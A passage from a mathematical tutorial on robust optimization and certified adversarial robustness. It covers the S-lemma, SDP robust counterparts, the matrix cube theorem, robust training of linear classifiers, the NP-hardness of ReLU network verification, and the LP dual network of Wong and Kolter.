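$$z^\top A z \ge 0 \ \text{ implies } \ z^\top B z \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z$$

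if and only if there is a $\lambda \ge 0$ with $B - \lambda A \succeq 0$.

If such a $\lambda$ exists, then $z^\top Bz \ge \lambda z^\top Az \ge 0$ by weak duality. Conversely, a single multiplier always suffices, even when neither quadratic form is convex.

For example, let us maximize $4\zeta_1^2 + \zeta_1$ over the disc $\zeta_1^2 + \zeta_2^2 \le 1$. The maximum is 5, at $(1,0)$. There is also a local maximum at $(-1,0)$ with value 3, and a gradient search with small steps that starts at $\zeta_1 < -\tfrac18$ ends there. The multiplier $\lambda = 4.5$ nevertheless proves the correct bound, through the identity

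$$5 - 4\zeta_1^2 - \zeta_1 = 4.5\,(1 - \zeta_1^2 - \zeta_2^2) + 0.5\,(\zeta_1 - 1)^2 + 4.5\,\zeta_2^2.$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative in the disc, so the value never exceeds 5.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used the lemma to convert an uncertain quadratic constraint into an SDP. The constraint is

$$\|A(\zeta)x\|_2^2 \le 2b(\zeta)^\top x + c(\zeta) \quad \text{for all } \|\zeta\|_2 \le 1,$$

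where $A$, $b$ and $c$ are affine in $\zeta$. A change of coordinates turns any bounded ellipsoid into this ball. Put $z = (1,\zeta)$. Then $A(\zeta)x = F(x)z$ for a matrix $F(x)$ that is linear in $x$, and the right-hand side is $z^\top E(x)z$ for a symmetric matrix $E(x)$ that is affine in $x$. The constraint becomes

$$z^\top\big(E(x) - F(x)^\top F(x)\big)z \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } z^\top J z \ge 0, \qquad J = \mathrm{diag}(1,-1,\dots,-1).$$

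Here $z$ may be any vector $(t,\zeta)$ with $\|\zeta\|_2 \le |t|$, because multiplying $z$ by a number does not change the sign of either form. The S-lemma replaces this condition by $E(x) - F(x)^\top F(x) - \lambda J \succeq 0$ for some $\lambda \ge 0$. The product $F(x)^\top F(x)$ is still quadratic in $x$, but a standard fact about block matrices, the Schur complement lemma, removes it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} E(x) - \lambda J & F(x)^\top \\ F(x) & I \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

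Every entry is now affine in $x$ and $\lambda$, so this is an SDP constraint.

### Why a second ellipsoid can open a gap

The inner problem has no duality gap because it is a convex problem in other variables. The products of the entries of $z = (1,\zeta)$ form the matrix $Z = zz^\top$. A quadratic function of $\zeta$ is linear in $Z$, so its maximum does not change if we replace the set of such matrices by its convex hull. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe this hull for the unit ball in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*. It consists of all $Z \succeq 0$ whose first diagonal entry is 1 and whose other diagonal entries sum to at most 1. Maximizing a linear function over that set is an SDP, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the bound on the sum.

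The hull is no smaller, by the following argument. Any such $Z$ is a sum of terms $zz^\top$, though some of the vectors may violate $z^\top Jz \ge 0$ while others satisfy it strictly. If $z$ violates it and $w$ satisfies it strictly, we can replace them with $z\cos\theta + w\sin\theta$ and $w\cos\theta - z\sin\theta$. This leaves $zz^\top + ww^\top$ unchanged for every angle $\theta$, and at some angle one of the new vectors satisfies the inequality with equality. Repeating the step eventually leaves only vectors that correspond to points of the ball. With two ellipsoids, one angle would have to satisfy two conditions, and in general no angle does.

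A square is the simplest case. It is the intersection of the strips $|\zeta_1| \le 1$ and $|\zeta_2| \le 1$, and a strip is an ellipse stretched to infinite length. Consider

$$h(\zeta) = -2(\zeta_1 + \zeta_2 + \zeta_1\zeta_2),$$

which is the earlier problem of splitting three items into two groups, with one label fixed at 1 and the sign reversed. Its maximum over the square is 2, for instance at $(1,-1)$. Giving each of the inequalities $\zeta_1^2 \le 1$ and $\zeta_2^2 \le 1$ the multiplier 1 yields

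$$h(\zeta) \le h(\zeta) + (1 - \zeta_1^2) + (1 - \zeta_2^2) = 3 - (1 + \zeta_1 + \zeta_2)^2 \le 3,$$

and no other multipliers prove a better bound. The gap is therefore 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives $\zeta_1^2 + \zeta_2^2 \le 2$, the disc through the corners of the square. The maximum of $h$ over that disc is 3, reached at about $(0.37, -1.37)$, outside the square. For any number of ellipsoids that share a center, the multipliers similarly average the inequalities into a single ellipsoid that contains the uncertainty set, and the S-lemma gives the exact worst case over this larger set. The dual minimizes that worst case over the choice of multipliers, but the result may still exceed the worst case over the uncertainty set.

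### Which robust counterparts are tractable?

The 1998 paper worked out which combinations of constraint and uncertainty set lead to an explicit convex program:

| Uncertain constraint | One ellipsoid | Intersection of several ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | SOCP | SOCP |
| Convex quadratic | SDP | NP-hard in general |
| Second-order cone, $\lVert Ax+b\rVert_2 \le d^\top x + g$ | SDP, if separate ellipsoids describe $(A,b)$ and $(d,g)$ | NP-hard in general |
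| Semidefinite | NP-hard in general | NP-hard in general |

With quadratic constraints, it can be intractable even to test whether a single proposed decision is robust feasible. Suppose the constraint is $\sum_i (a_ix_i)^2 \le 1$ and $a$ ranges over a parallelepiped centered at the origin, which is an intersection of strips. The decision $x = (1,\dots,1)$ is robust feasible exactly when the parallelepiped lies inside the unit ball, and checking this is known to be NP-hard.

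Checking a robust semidefinite constraint can be NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is a single ball. Consider the constraint $I - \sum_i u_iA_i \succeq 0$ for all $\|u\|_2 \le 1$. For a fixed unit vector $\xi$, the worst $u$ makes $\xi^\top(\sum_i u_iA_i)\xi$ equal to the square root of $\sum_i(\xi^\top A_i\xi)^2$. Checking the constraint therefore requires maximizing this sum, a fourth-degree polynomial in $\xi$, over the unit sphere. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski chose the matrices so that the maximum reaches a known value exactly when a given list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete.

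Some useful cases are tractable even though the problem is NP-hard in general. In the truss problem, the uncertain load enters a semidefinite constraint only through a term $\beta d^\top + d\beta^\top$, where $d$ is a fixed vector and $\beta$ ranges over an ellipsoid. The S-lemma turns the robust version of this constraint into an explicit SDP, which made it possible to compute the robust cantilever exactly. For a second-order cone constraint in which one ellipsoid affects both sides, Nemirovski gives an efficient test of whether a decision is robust feasible. Solvers can use such a test, but the methods that do so are much slower on large problems than methods for an explicit SDP.

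### Safe approximations

When the robust counterpart is intractable, the planner can look for a safe approximation, which is a tractable system of convex constraints, possibly with extra variables, whose solutions $x$ are all robust feasible. It may reject some robust feasible decisions. Exact verification of neural networks is also NP-hard, and the certificates that convex relaxations provide for them are safe in the same sense.

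A natural measure of the loss would be the difference between the two optimal values, but an approximation can have no solution at all when the true problem has one, and the difference is then infinite. Nemirovski instead scales the uncertainty. Let the data be the nominal values plus perturbations from $\rho\mathcal{Z}$, where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a convex set that contains zero and $\rho$ is the perturbation level. Write $X_\rho$ for the set of robust feasible decisions at that level and $\hat X_\rho$ for the set that the approximation accepts. The approximation has tightness factor $\vartheta$ if

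$$X_{\vartheta\rho} \subseteq \hat X_\rho \subseteq X_\rho \quad \text{for every } \rho > 0.$$

A decision that the approximation rejects at level $\rho$ may be safe at that level, but it is unsafe at some level no greater than $\vartheta\rho$, up to rounding at the boundary. Engineers often know the size of their errors only roughly, so a factor $\vartheta$ of 1.5 or 2 may matter little to them.

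If $\mathcal{Z}$ is bounded, symmetric about the origin and $L$-dimensional, a safe approximation with factor $L$ always exists. We can choose $2L$ points whose convex hull contains $\mathcal{Z}$ and lies inside $L\mathcal{Z}$, and writing one constraint for each point gives the approximation. With 40 independent errors, however, the planner would have to protect against perturbations up to 40 times too large.

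Duality does much better for quadratic constraints. With several ellipsoids $\zeta^\top Q_j\zeta \le 1$, the planner gives each its own multiplier $\lambda_j$ and otherwise writes the same SDP as before. By weak duality, every solution is robust feasible. Ben-Tal and colleagues report a tightness factor of 1 for a single ellipsoid, at most $\pi/2$ for a box, and at most

$$\sqrt{3.6 + 2\ln\Big(\sum_j \mathrm{rank}\,Q_j\Big)}$$

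in general. The last bound grows so slowly that it is still below 6.1 when the ranks add up to 15 million.

They tested such an approximation on an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring to bring the signal's strength in different directions as close as possible to a target pattern. The ordinary least-squares design has a distance of 0.014 from the target if the weights are exact. With random errors of up to 2% in each weight, the distance ranged from 2.9 to 19.6 in a sample of 100 antennas. The possible errors form a box, so the exact robust counterpart belongs to an intractable class. The approximate counterpart gave a design with a distance of 0.025, which random errors of 2% barely changed. The approximation may have missed a somewhat better robust design, but that loss is small compared with the least-squares design's error when the weights are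 inexact.

### The matrix cube theorem

For semidefinite constraints, the best-known guarantee concerns a box. Let $A_0(x),\dots,A_L(x)$ be symmetric matrices that are affine in $x$, and require

$$A_0(x) + \rho\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\zeta_\ell A_\ell(x) \succeq 0 \quad \text{for all } |\zeta_\ell| \le 1.$$

For a fixed $x$, this means checking whether a cube lies inside the solution set of a linear matrix inequality, which is called the matrix cube problem. The problem arises in control theory, and *Inclusion constants for free spectrahedra with applications to quantum incompatibility* (2025) notes that it is NP-hard in general. *Dilations, Linear Matrix Inequalities, the Matrix Cube Problem and Beta Distributions* (2014) points out that the problem includes maximizing a positive definite quadratic form over a box as a special case.

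The safe approximation looks for matrices $X_1,\dots,X_L$ with

$$X_\ell \succeq A_\ell(x), \qquad X_\ell \succeq -A_\ell(x), \qquad A_0(x) \succeq \rho\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} X_\ell.$$

This is an SDP in $x$ and the $X_\ell$. It is safe because $X_\ell + \zeta_\ell A_\ell(x) \succeq 0$ for every $\zeta_\ell$ between $-1$ and $1$, so no perturbation can subtract more than $\rho\sum_\ell X_\ell$ from $A_0(x)$.

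The matrix cube theorem bounds the tightness factor. Let $\mu$ be the largest possible rank among the perturbation matrices $A_1(x),\dots,A_L(x)$. The factor is at most $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ if $\mu \le 2$, and at most $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\mu}$ for larger ranks. This bound does not depend on the number of perturbations or the size of the matrices. For $\mu = 4$, Nemirovski's version of the theorem gives a tighter bound of 2, compared with about 3.14 from the general formula.

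Two perturbations of a $2\times 2$ matrix show where the loss comes from. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \rho\,\zeta_1\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \rho\,\zeta_2\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The smaller eigenvalue is $1 - \rho\sqrt{\zeta_1^2 + \zeta_2^2}$, so the constraint holds throughout the box for $\rho$ up to $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. In the approximation, each $X_\ell$ must have trace at least 2, because $A_\ell$ has eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$. The sum $X_1 + X_2$ then has trace at least 4 and an eigenvalue of at least 2, so the approximation is feasible only for $\rho \le 0.5$. The ratio between the two limits is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The gap arises because the approximation bounds each perturbation separately, as if both could have their full effect in the same direction. With more matrices of this kind, at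 evenly spaced angles, the ratio approaches $\pi/2$.

*Dilation theory* (2020) describes the approximation as a "free" relaxation that lets each $\zeta_\ell$ be a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between $-1$ and $1$ instead of a number. This enlarges the uncertainty set, and the enlarged problem is tractable. The 2014 paper on dilations proved that the theorem's constant is sharp, meaning that for matrices of a given size, no smaller factor holds for every number of perturbations.

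Ranks are often small in practice. Suppose an engineer wants to stabilize a system whose state $x$ changes at a rate $Ax + Bu$, where $u$ is the control, and she knows each entry of $A$ and $B$ only to within an interval. She looks for a feedback rule $u = Kx$ and one quadratic function of the state that decreases along every trajectory, whatever the true entries are. This problem is NP-hard, but changing a single entry of $A$ or $B$ changes the corresponding matrix inequality by a matrix of rank at most 2. Ben-Tal and colleagues conclude that if the SDP finds no such rule and function for intervals of a given width, none exist for intervals $\pi/2$ times as wide.

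## Why does the argument work for linear classifiers and fail for networks with a hidden layer?

A linear classifier assigns the label $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w^\top x + b$. If $y$ is the correct label, the margin is $y(w^\top x + b)$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$, and the largest possible drop over a norm ball is the ball's support function at $w$. Therefore

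$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; y\big(w^\top(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y(w^\top x+b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. Take $w = (3,-1)$, $b = 0$ and the input $(1,1)$ with label $+1$, so that the margin is 2. If each coordinate can move by $0.4$, the worst perturbation is $(-0.4, 0.4)$. The margin falls by $0.4 \cdot 4 = 1.6$ and stays positive, so the input has a certificate.

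For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the drop is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large when the input has many coordinates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, each in its worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

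Training can take the worst case into account at little extra cost. Let $\ell$ be a convex loss that decreases as the margin grows. The worst-case loss on one training point is then

$$\ell\big(y(w^\top x+b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The expression in brackets is concave in $(w,b)$, and a decreasing convex function of a concave function is convex. Robust training therefore remains a convex problem. Generic convex solvers can still be slow on large data sets, and Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) developed faster ones in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*.

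The inner problem here maximizes a convex function of $\delta$, which is intractable in general. It is easy for a linear classifier because $\delta$ affects the loss only through the single number $w^\top\delta$. This number ranges over an interval, and a convex function on an interval is largest at an endpoint. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro et al., 2023) proves the corresponding formula for any norm and any convex, lower-semicontinuous loss. In least-squares regression with coefficients $\beta$, for example, the worst-case squared error is $(|y - x^\top\beta| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$.

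With more than two classes, the margin of the true class $y$ over a rival $j$ falls in the worst case by $\varepsilon\|w_y - w_j\|_*$, where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the two classes' weights. Certifying a prediction requires only this formula, because each rival can be checked separately. But the usual training loss combines all the rivals, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single perturbation usually cannot be the worst one for all of them. Inserting every worst-case margin into that loss therefore gives an upper bound that may not be exact.

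### Robustness as a form of regularization

Regularization adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, usually to make a classifier perform better on new data. The support vector machine, for instance, minimizes such a penalty plus the hinge loss $\max(1-m, 0)$, where $m$ is the margin. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this is equivalent to a robust problem without a penalty. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every $w$ and $b$

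$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i \max\big(1-y_i(w^\top(x_i+\delta_i)+b),\,0\big) \;=\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\big(1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b),\,0\big).$$

The adversary on the left has one budget $c$ for the whole training set. Each unit of budget used on a point with a margin below 1 raises the loss by $\|w\|_*$, while a point with a larger margin requires some budget before its loss starts to rise. The adversary therefore does best to use the whole budget on a point that the classifier already gets wrong.

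Suppose $\|w\|_* = 1$ and $c = 1$. If the only training point has margin 3, the adversary can lower it to 2. The hinge loss stays at zero, but the penalty on the right is 1, so the two sides differ. If the data also include a point with margin $-1$, the adversary can raise that point's loss from 2 to 3, and the two sides agree. When the data are not separable, every choice of $w$ and $b$ misclassifies some point, so the two sides always agree. For separable data, the right side is only an upper bound. Support vector machines normally penalize the square of the norm, but Xu and colleagues note that this makes no difference once the user adjusts $c$.

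In the previous section's formulas, the adversary has a separate budget $\varepsilon$ for each point, so the robust loss is $\sum_i \max(1 - m_i + \varepsilon\|w\|_*, 0)$, with the norm inside each term. Separate budgets would cover every way of dividing a shared budget $c$ among the $n$ points only if each point had a budget of $c$, and the total could then reach $nc$. Xu and colleagues consider this too conservative for noisy training data. But separate budgets are the natural model for a classifier in use, because an attacker can alter every image it receives.

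Training also depends on whether the norm is inside the loss or added to it as a penalty. If $\varepsilon\|w\|_* = 1$, a point with margin 10 contributes nothing to the robust hinge loss, but an added penalty remains however confident the classifier is. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes robust training of linear models as translating the data relative to the loss, and weight decay, a standard penalty on the weights, as rescaling the loss. The difference mattered in an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on an MNIST network. Training on perturbed images with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ worked well, but an $\ell_1$ penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only $0.0025$ was too strong, and the network never got below 5% error on the training set.

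Regression with a single data point shows how robust training differs from ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues take $y = 1$ and an input $x$ of Euclidean length 1. The best coefficients have the form $\beta = \alpha x$, so robust training minimizes $|1-\alpha| + \varepsilon|\alpha|$. The solution is $\alpha = 1$, a perfect fit, for every $\varepsilon$ below 1 and drops to $\alpha = 0$ when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1. Ridge regression, which adds $\lambda\alpha^2$ to the squared error, gives $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so the coefficient shrinks gradually as $\lambda$ grows. More generally, when there are more parameters than data points and the inputs are linearly independent, robust regression fits the data exactly for all $\varepsilon$ up to a positive threshold, while ridge regression does so only in the limit as its penalty goes to zero.

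### Two neurons in a hidden layer

A classifier can be nonlinear in its input and still have a robust loss that can be computed exactly if the adversary perturbs its features instead of its input. Suppose the classifier computes $w^\top\Phi(x) + b$ for a fixed nonlinear map $\Phi$. If the adversary may add any vector of bounded norm to $\Phi(x)$, all the formulas above hold with $\Phi(x)$ in place of $x$. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) adopts this model because it keeps the inner maximization exactly solvable. Xu and colleagues also showed that, under mild conditions, a small change in the input causes only a small change in $\Phi(x)$, so protection against small changes in $\Phi(x)$ also protects against small changes in the input. But a ball around $\Phi(x)$ contains many vectors that no input produces, and requiring robustness to all of them may be far too strict.

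To get an exact answer, we have to follow $\delta$ through the nonlinear map. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-1,1]$, the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1 around the origin, and let the margin be

$$m(x) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Each neuron can be on or off, so the sum of the two ReLUs is the largest of four linear functions: $0$, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and $2x_1$. None of them exceeds 2 in the square. The network is therefore robust, with a margin of at least $0.5$ throughout the square and exactly $0.5$ everywhere on the edge $x_1 = 1$.

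The margin in this example is concave in $x$, so minimizing it is not a convex problem. A gradient search can again stall where both neurons are off. If the second neuron had a positive output weight, the margin would be $2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. This function bends downward as $x$ moves along the line $x_1 = x_2$ and upward as $x$ moves along $x_1 = -x_2$, so it is neither concave nor convex.

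With one hidden layer and no negative output weights, the margin is convex for inputs of one of the two classes, so its minimum is easy to find. For inputs of the other class, the margin changes sign and becomes concave, which makes the minimum harder to find.

The robust counterpart relied on strong duality for the inner problem. For a network, only weak duality is guaranteed, so the best dual bound may be lower than the true minimum. In the example, a standard linear relaxation proves only $m \ge -0.5$, which is 1 below the true minimum, so it fails to certify robustness even though the network is robust.

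### Verification is NP-hard

No other reformulation can be both exact and efficient for all networks, unless P equals NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed input. To show that finding one is hard, they encode 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list has at least one true literal among its three. A literal is a variable or its negation.

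The encoding fits into a single hidden layer. Let $x_k \in [0,1]$ stand for the $k$-th variable, and write a negated variable as $1 - x_k$. With $q_{i1}, q_{i2}, q_{i3}$ for the literals of clause $i$, define the margin

$$m(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_{i1} - q_{i2} - q_{i3}) + \sum_k \big(x_k - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_k - 1)\big).$$

Each term in the first sum is zero when the literals of its clause add up to at least 1. Each term in the second is the distance from $x_k$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. So $m$ is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly when $x$ is a true-or-false assignment that satisfies every clause. A proof that the margin is positive throughout the box is a proof that the clauses cannot all be true. (The device that Katz and colleagues used to force the inputs toward 0 or 1 also lets the value $\tfrac12$ through. The second sum repairs this.)

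ReLUs make the problem difficult. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that the problem reduces to an LP if every neuron passes on its input unchanged. It also reduces to an LP once we know which ReLUs are on, but $k$ neurons allow up to $2^k$ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm avoids splitting into cases where it can, and Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out success on particular networks.

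The problem remains hard under natural restrictions on the network. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is still NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Depth makes this possible, since a deep network can have exponentially many linear pieces even on an interval. In the instances the paper constructs, the output either reaches 0 somewhere or is at least $\tfrac12$ everywhere, so even a rough estimate of the minimum would solve the hard problem. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends the hardness to networks with random noise in every weight and bias, which shows that it does not depend on finely tuned weights.

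### Training would be nonconvex anyway

Suppose that we could compute every worst-case loss exactly. The training problem would still be nonconvex, because the output weights multiply activations that themselves depend on the first layer's weights. A single neuron is enough to show this. Let the score be $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, with $v$ and $w$ nonnegative, and take a training input $x = 1$ with label $-1$ that the adversary can move by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst move is to $1+\varepsilon$, so the exact robust hinge loss is

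$$1 + (1+\varepsilon)\,vw.$$

The loss is 1 at $(w,v) = (2,0)$ and at $(0,2)$, but $2+\varepsilon$ at their midpoint $(1,1)$. A convex function could not exceed 1 there, so the loss is not convex in $(w,v)$.

Training can also be convex when the inner maximum is hard to compute. If we fix the first layer and train only the output weights, the margin is linear in those weights for each perturbation. The worst-case loss is then a maximum of convex functions, so training is a convex problem. But computing the worst-case loss at even one training point requires the inner maximum, which is NP-hard in general. A tighter relaxation can therefore improve the bound on the loss without making the training problem more convex.

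Exact training also appears to be harder than exact verification. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) credits Bertschinger and colleagues with a proof that training a network with one hidden layer is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) traces the hardness to the products of parameters and activations. These products do not arise in verification, where the weights are fixed. Some two-layer training problems still have an exact convex reformulation in a larger set of variables.

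### An adversary who moves the distribution

Strong duality returns, even for a nonconvex loss, if the adversary perturbs the distribution of the data instead of each input separately. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measure the change by a Wasserstein distance. Think of the distribution $P_0$ as a pile of probability that the adversary can rearrange into another distribution $P$. With squared Euclidean distance as the cost of moving a unit of probability, $W(P,P_0)$ is the smallest total cost of the rearrangement. For a continuous loss $\ell$ and a budget $\rho > 0$,

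$$\sup_{W(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(X)] = \inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(X)]\Big\}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(x_0) = \sup_x\big\{\ell(x) - \gamma\|x-x_0\|_2^2\big\}.$$

For any continuous loss function of $x$, the expected loss is linear in $P$, since an equal mixture of two distributions has the average of their expected losses. The distributions within the budget form a convex set, so the adversary's problem is convex, although it has infinitely many variables. It also satisfies Slater's condition, because $P_0$ lies strictly within the budget.

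An example with one neuron and one data point shows this. Let the loss be $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, put all the probability at $x = 0$, and set $\rho = \tfrac14$. An adversary who must move all the probability together can get only as far as $x = \tfrac12$, where the loss is still zero. If the adversary can split the probability, it can move a quarter of it to $x = 1$ and leave the rest at $x = 0$, which uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of $\tfrac14$. No other redistribution within the budget does better, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ never exceeds $x^2$, so at $\gamma = 1$ we have $\phi_1(0) = 0$ and the dual bound is also $\tfrac14$.

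The distributional bound covers a stronger adversary, so it also holds for one who moves each input within the same budget. However, it bounds only the average loss and does not certify the classification of any particular image.

Duality removes the gap for the distribution as a whole, and the dual has a single variable $\gamma$. But using the dual requires the expectation of $\phi_\gamma$, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) emphasizes. Each data point requires a separate maximization over $x$, which is again a nonconcave problem for a network. Sinha and colleagues adapt the 3-SAT argument to show that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

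A large penalty makes this search easy if the loss $\ell$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The term $-\gamma\|x-x_0\|_2^2$ adds downward curvature of $2\gamma$ in every direction. Once $2\gamma$ exceeds $L$, the function inside $\phi_\gamma$ is strongly concave, and gradient ascent finds its only maximum. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small budget, so the guarantee covers only small perturbations.

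The slope of a ReLU jumps at its kink, and no finite $\gamma$ can outweigh the jump. For the loss $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ again, with a data point at $x_0 = 0.45$ and $\gamma = 5$, gradient ascent from $x_0$ stays there and returns 0. But at $x = 0.65$, the loss minus the penalty is $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. Increasing $\gamma$ to 50 removes this second maximum, but the same problem then occurs for a data point at $0.495$.

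Sinha and colleagues therefore replace ReLUs with exponential linear units, which have no kink. In their main MNIST experiment, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. When they halved the penalty to train against larger perturbations, the problem was no longer strongly concave for more than 10% of the data, and the method became a heuristic like ordinary adversarial training. It also did worse than the other methods against large attacks. Even with a smooth loss and a large penalty, they prove only that training converges to a stationary point, because the loss remains nonconvex in the weights. The guarantee does not extend to costs based on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because subtracting a multiple of the squared $\ell_\infty$ norm does not add downward curvature in every direction.

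## How does the dual of a linear program bound the worst-case loss of a deep network?

The two-neuron network of the previous section has the margin

$$m(x) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

on the square where both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$. Its true minimum there is $0.5$. The crudest way to bound it is interval arithmetic, which passes only a range for each neuron through the network. Both neurons have inputs between $-2$ and $2$, so their outputs lie between 0 and 2, and the margin is at least $2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5$. This bound is too low to certify anything. It allows both neurons to reach 2 at once, which would require $x_1 = 2$, a point outside the square.

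A linear program (LP) can take into account that the two neurons share an input. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, relaxed a whole network to an LP and found that the dual of this LP is a network almost the same as the one that computes gradients during training. This let them bound the worst-case loss without an LP solver and train the network to minimize that bound.

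### From the network to a linear program

Let $z_1$ be the perturbed input. Each layer computes $\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i$, and the next layer receives $z_{i+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z_{i+1})$. The last vector, $\hat z_k$, holds the class scores. If $c$ is $1$ for the correct class, $-1$ for one rival and $0$ elsewhere, then $c^\top\hat z_k$ is the margin of the correct class over that rival.

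Everything here is linear except the ReLUs. Suppose we know pre-activation bounds $\ell \le \hat z \le u$ for each neuron. If $u \le 0$, the neuron is always off and $z = 0$. If $\ell \ge 0$, it is always on and $z = \hat z$. Only unstable neurons, with $\ell < 0 < u$, need a relaxation. Wong and Kolter replace the bent graph of such a neuron by its convex hull, the triangle

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u}{u-\ell}(\hat z - \ell).$$

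The third inequality is the chord from one end of the graph to the other. Ehlers had used the same triangle in 2017 as one step of an exact verifier. With $T_{ij}$ for the triangle of neuron $j$ in layer $i$, or for the appropriate line if the neuron is stable, the relaxed problem is

$$\min\; c^\top \hat z_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z_1 - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \quad (\hat z_{ij}, z_{ij}) \in T_{ij}.$$

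This is an LP. Every real perturbation gives a feasible point, so the LP's optimum is at most the true worst-case margin.

In the example, $\ell = -2$ and $u = 2$ for both neurons, so the chord constraint is $z \le \hat z/2 + 1$. One optimal solution of the LP sets $x = (1, 0)$, which gives both neurons the input 1. Each would output 1 in the real network, but the triangle allows $1.5$ for each, so the LP's optimum is $2.5 - 3 = -0.5$. This improves on interval arithmetic but is still negative.

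### The dual network

The LP has variables for every neuron, and solving it for each image and each rival class is far too slow inside a training loop. But any feasible dual solution gives a lower bound on the LP's optimum, and feasible dual solutions are easy to construct for this LP.

Attach a vector of multipliers $\nu_{i+1}$ to the equations $\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i$, and nonnegative multipliers to the three sides of each triangle. Define

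$$\nu_k = -c, \qquad \hat\nu_i = W_i^\top\nu_{i+1}.$$

$\hat\nu_{ij}$ is the weight that the later layers place on the output of neuron $j$ in layer $i$. If it is positive, raising that output lowers the bound on the margin, so the adversary wants the output to be large. Only the chord limits the output from above, so the whole weight goes to the chord's multiplier. If $\hat\nu_{ij}$ is negative, the adversary wants a small output. Two sides of the triangle limit the output from below, and the weight can be split between them in any proportion. Assigning a share $\alpha_{ij}$ to $z \ge \hat z$ and the rest to $z \ge 0$ is equivalent to using the single constraint $z \ge \alpha_{ij}\hat z$.

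The dual constraints then determine the weight on the neuron's input:

$$\nu_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the neuron is always off,}\\ \hat\nu_{ij} & \text{if it is always on,}\\ \dfrac{u_{ij}}{u_{ij}-\ell_{ij}}\,\hat\nu_{ij} & \text{if it is unstable and } \hat\nu_{ij} \ge 0,\\ \alpha_{ij}\,\hat\nu_{ij} & \text{if it is unstable and } \hat\nu_{ij} < 0. \end{cases}$$

These rules start from $-c$ at the output and compute all the multipliers in one pass back to the input. Ordinary backpropagation also multiplies by the transposed weight matrices, and at each ReLU it multiplies by 1 or 0, depending on whether the neuron is on. The dual network differs only at the unstable neurons, where it multiplies by a number between 0 and 1.

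The value of the dual solution is

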